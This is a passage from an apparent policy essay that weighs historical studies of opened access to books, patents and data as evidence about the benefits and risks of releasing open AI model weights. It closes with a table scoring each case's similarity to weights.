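Even if people responded to weights exactly as they did to books, the historical estimates would not measure the total effect. Most of them measure the difference between opened material and a comparison group, so they count work diverted from the comparison group to the opened material twice, as a loss for one and a gain for the other. *Anchors Away* lists the assumption that rules this out, which statisticians call no interference and which requires that one person's treatment not affect another person's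 outcome.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the two groups are the same size and that a fraction d of the opened group's gain came from the comparison group. Then

true growth = measured gain × (1 − d) / (1 + d)

If a quarter of the gain came from the comparison group, true growth is 60% of the measured gain. If half did, true growth is a third of the measured gain, and if all of it did, there was no growth. The formula also doesn't account for work that moved from outside both groups. A mathematician who cited a cheap German book instead of an American one would raise the estimate for the German book without adding to mathematics, and comparing it with Swiss books would not reveal this.

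Citations are most exposed to this problem because an author can easily replace one reference with another. Counts of papers per scientist, as in the study of the 1914 break, or of patents per region, as in the study of patent libraries, are less exposed. A scientist who only changes topics doesn't publish more papers. But even these counts are relative, since resources can move between fields or regions.

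Diversion is not pure waste, though. Researchers who switch to a new open model presumably prefer it and may do better work with it.

### Rare disasters and striking successes

The average outcome of a few releases can look good even when each release carries a small chance of disaster. If 99 releases in 100 each bring a benefit of 1 unit and the other one causes a loss of 200, the average release does a net harm of about 1 unit. But someone who studied ten such releases would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster and concluding that releases are beneficial.

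The economic studies cover roughly ten occasions on which access opened. Even if none led to a disaster, the record would be statistically consistent with a risk as high as 26% per opening, because at that rate ten openings in a row would still pass without disaster about one time in 20. The real risk from cheaper mathematics books, for example, was surely far lower. But ten openings without a disaster can't rule out a risk of one in a hundred, which would be unacceptable if the disaster were a pandemic. Tests of what a model can do, and knowledge of what an attack requires, are better evidence about such risks than the historical averages.

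Economists also tend to study striking shocks because they need a change that was sudden, well documented and large enough to detect. The knowledge involved was often exceptional too. The US government, for example, reprinted German science because it was among the best in the world. Releasing a typical model in the usual way should therefore have less effect than these shocks did.

Journals' preference for statistically significant results adds to this bias. Suppose that the true effect on the German reprints was only 0.10 extra citations a year, a rise of a third, and that journals published only significant results. With Biasi and Moser's margin of error, an estimate has to exceed about 0.17 to be significant, and the estimates that do would average 0.22. A true effect of 0.10 could therefore easily have produced their published figure of 0.20. Their other comparisons support the conclusion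 that citations rose, but the size of the rise is less certain. Journals do publish some null results, including the trial of free articles and the study of gene patents, so this preference excludes only some of them.

### Why the estimates may be too low

Some differences between weights and books work in the other direction. The translations that Biasi and Moser left out may account for a lot of use, because successful reprints were more likely to be translated. The most-cited book in their study is a text on mathematical physics by Richard Courant and David Hilbert. The German original received 243 English-language citations up to 1970, while the English version had more than 16,000 by 2016. The English version had decades longer to collect citations and might have appeared without the reprint program, but the comparison shows how much use the main estimate could miss.

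Any ideas that spread from the reprints to the comparison groups would also lower the estimates. The books reached only people who could read German and get one of a few hundred copies. An open-weight model works in many languages and performs tasks for people who couldn't do them before.

These arguments are strongest for people who have no good substitute and who work on a computer, and weak for researchers who already use closed models. They also apply to harm. Anyone who thinks the historical findings understate the benefits because a model supplies skill should expect the model to supply skill to attackers too.

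### How close each case comes to weights

The table scores each case on whether the released thing does work itself, whether people can copy it almost for free, and whether it is hard to take back. A "yes" is worth two points and a "partly" is worth one. Five or six points count as high closeness, three or four as medium, and fewer as low. The scores are rough judgments and give each feature equal weight. The last column rates how well the evidence separates cause from coincidence, and no case with high closeness has strong evidence.

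| Case | Does work itself | Nearly free to copy | Hard to take back | Closeness to weights | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Weak |
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | Moderate |
| Open-source software | Yes | Yes | Yes | High | None, for lack of a comparison group |
| Published software flaws | Partly | Yes | Yes | High | Moderate |
| Celera's gene data, once public | No | Yes | Yes | Medium | Strong |
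| Free journal articles | No | Yes | Yes | Medium | Strong, but only for 12 months |
| Engineered mice and cell lines | Yes | Partly | Partly | Medium | Moderate |
| Civilian nuclear help | Yes | No | Partly | Medium | Weak |
| Reprinted German books | No | No | Yes | Low | Moderate |
| Patent libraries | No | No | Yes | Low | Moderate |
| Bell's patents | No | No | Yes | Low | Moderate |
| German chemical patents | No | No | Yes | Low | Moderate |
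| Japan's technical books | No | No | Yes | Low | Moderate |
| East German espionage | No | No | Yes | Low | Weak |
| Witch-hunting manuals | No | No | Yes | Low | Weak |
| The scientific break of 1914 | No | No | No | Low | Strong |
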